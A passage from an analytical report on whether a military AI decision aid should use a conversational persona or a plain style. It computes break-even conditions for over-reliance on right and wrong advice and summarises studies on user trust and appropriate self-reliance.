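The stripped style lowers acceptance of wrong advice by ten percentage points and of right advice by five. Because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, users reject four more right recommendations in every 100 and accept two fewer wrong ones, a net increase of two mistakes.

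The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the fall in acceptance of right advice, and *b* the fall in acceptance of wrong advice. Per recommendation, the stripped style gains (1 − *p*)*b* correct decisions and loses *pa*. The two are equal when

*p* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, the stripped style produces more correct decisions only if the aid is right less than two thirds of the time.

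Counting decisions treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true in military work. If accepting wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the stripped style reduces total harm when

*k* > *pa* / [(1 − *p*)*b*]

The table applies both conditions to the invented acceptance rates.

| Share of advice that is right | Change in correct decisions per 100 | *k* must exceed |
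|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | −2 | 2 |
| 90% | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | −4.25 | 9.5 |

General wariness becomes harder to justify as the aid improves. At 95% reliability, accepting a wrong recommendation would have to be almost ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one for general wariness to be justified.

The estimates from Yazan and colleagues' experiment on wrong answers (*a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.18) give a similar break-even point of 64%, although this figure is very uncertain.

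The result also depends on what happens after an officer rejects a recommendation. An officer who rejects a bad route still has to find a good one. If that succeeds only half the time, the chat style leads to 80 correct decisions and the stripped style to 77. But an officer who doubts a good route may check it and choose it after all. If this happens with half of the good routes that officers first reject, and they always find a good route after rejecting a bad one, both styles lead to 86 correct decisions. The stripped style then adds checking time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

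People who give up on the aid lose all of its help. Suppose officers would make 70 correct decisions in 100 working alone and 82 with the stripped version. If one in ten abandoned it, the average for the whole staff would fall to 80.8. Tests of a style should therefore also count the people who stopped using the aid.

### Keeping follow-up questions without the persona

An aid can drop its name, warmth and courtesies and still let officers ask questions. Some evidence supports treating the user's questions separately from the model's. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' comparison found DumT's answers clearer partly because they left out follow-up questions, and people in the course-of-action trial mostly used the chat to answer the assistant's offers. A plain aid could stop asking whether the officer wants more detail and still respond when the officer types "Why this route?"

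Keeping a conversational style may also preserve some over-reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared ways of explaining an aid's warnings about cyberattacks on drones.

| Result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Appropriate self-reliance (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

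Appropriate self-reliance measures how well people keep to their own judgement when they are right to do so. More than half of the fall in this measure came with the dashboard, so the explanations themselves seem to have caused much of it. Conversation was associated with a further fall and brought no gain in accuracy over the dashboard. Participants' trust ratings were almost identical for the two (4.23 and 4.20).

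The experiment did not remove a persona from the chat, so it cannot show whether an impersonal chat would have done better. It does suggest using chat only for what a fixed display cannot provide. The estimate, its source and any missing data could stay on the screen, where an officer can check them, and the chat could handle questions the designer did not foresee.

Letting users choose the style, as OpenAI does, would suit different tastes. But the people who most enjoy a warm manner might also be the most influenced by it, and none of these studies tested that. A headquarters could let users choose the style for drafting memos and keep a fixed, plain format for recommendations.

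A plain aid can keep some courtesy with little added risk of over-trust. Even greetings attached to answers barely raised reliance in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, and a greeting on the opening screen is well away from any recommendation. The aid can also keep the considerate timing that helped people in Parasuraman and Miller's flight simulator.
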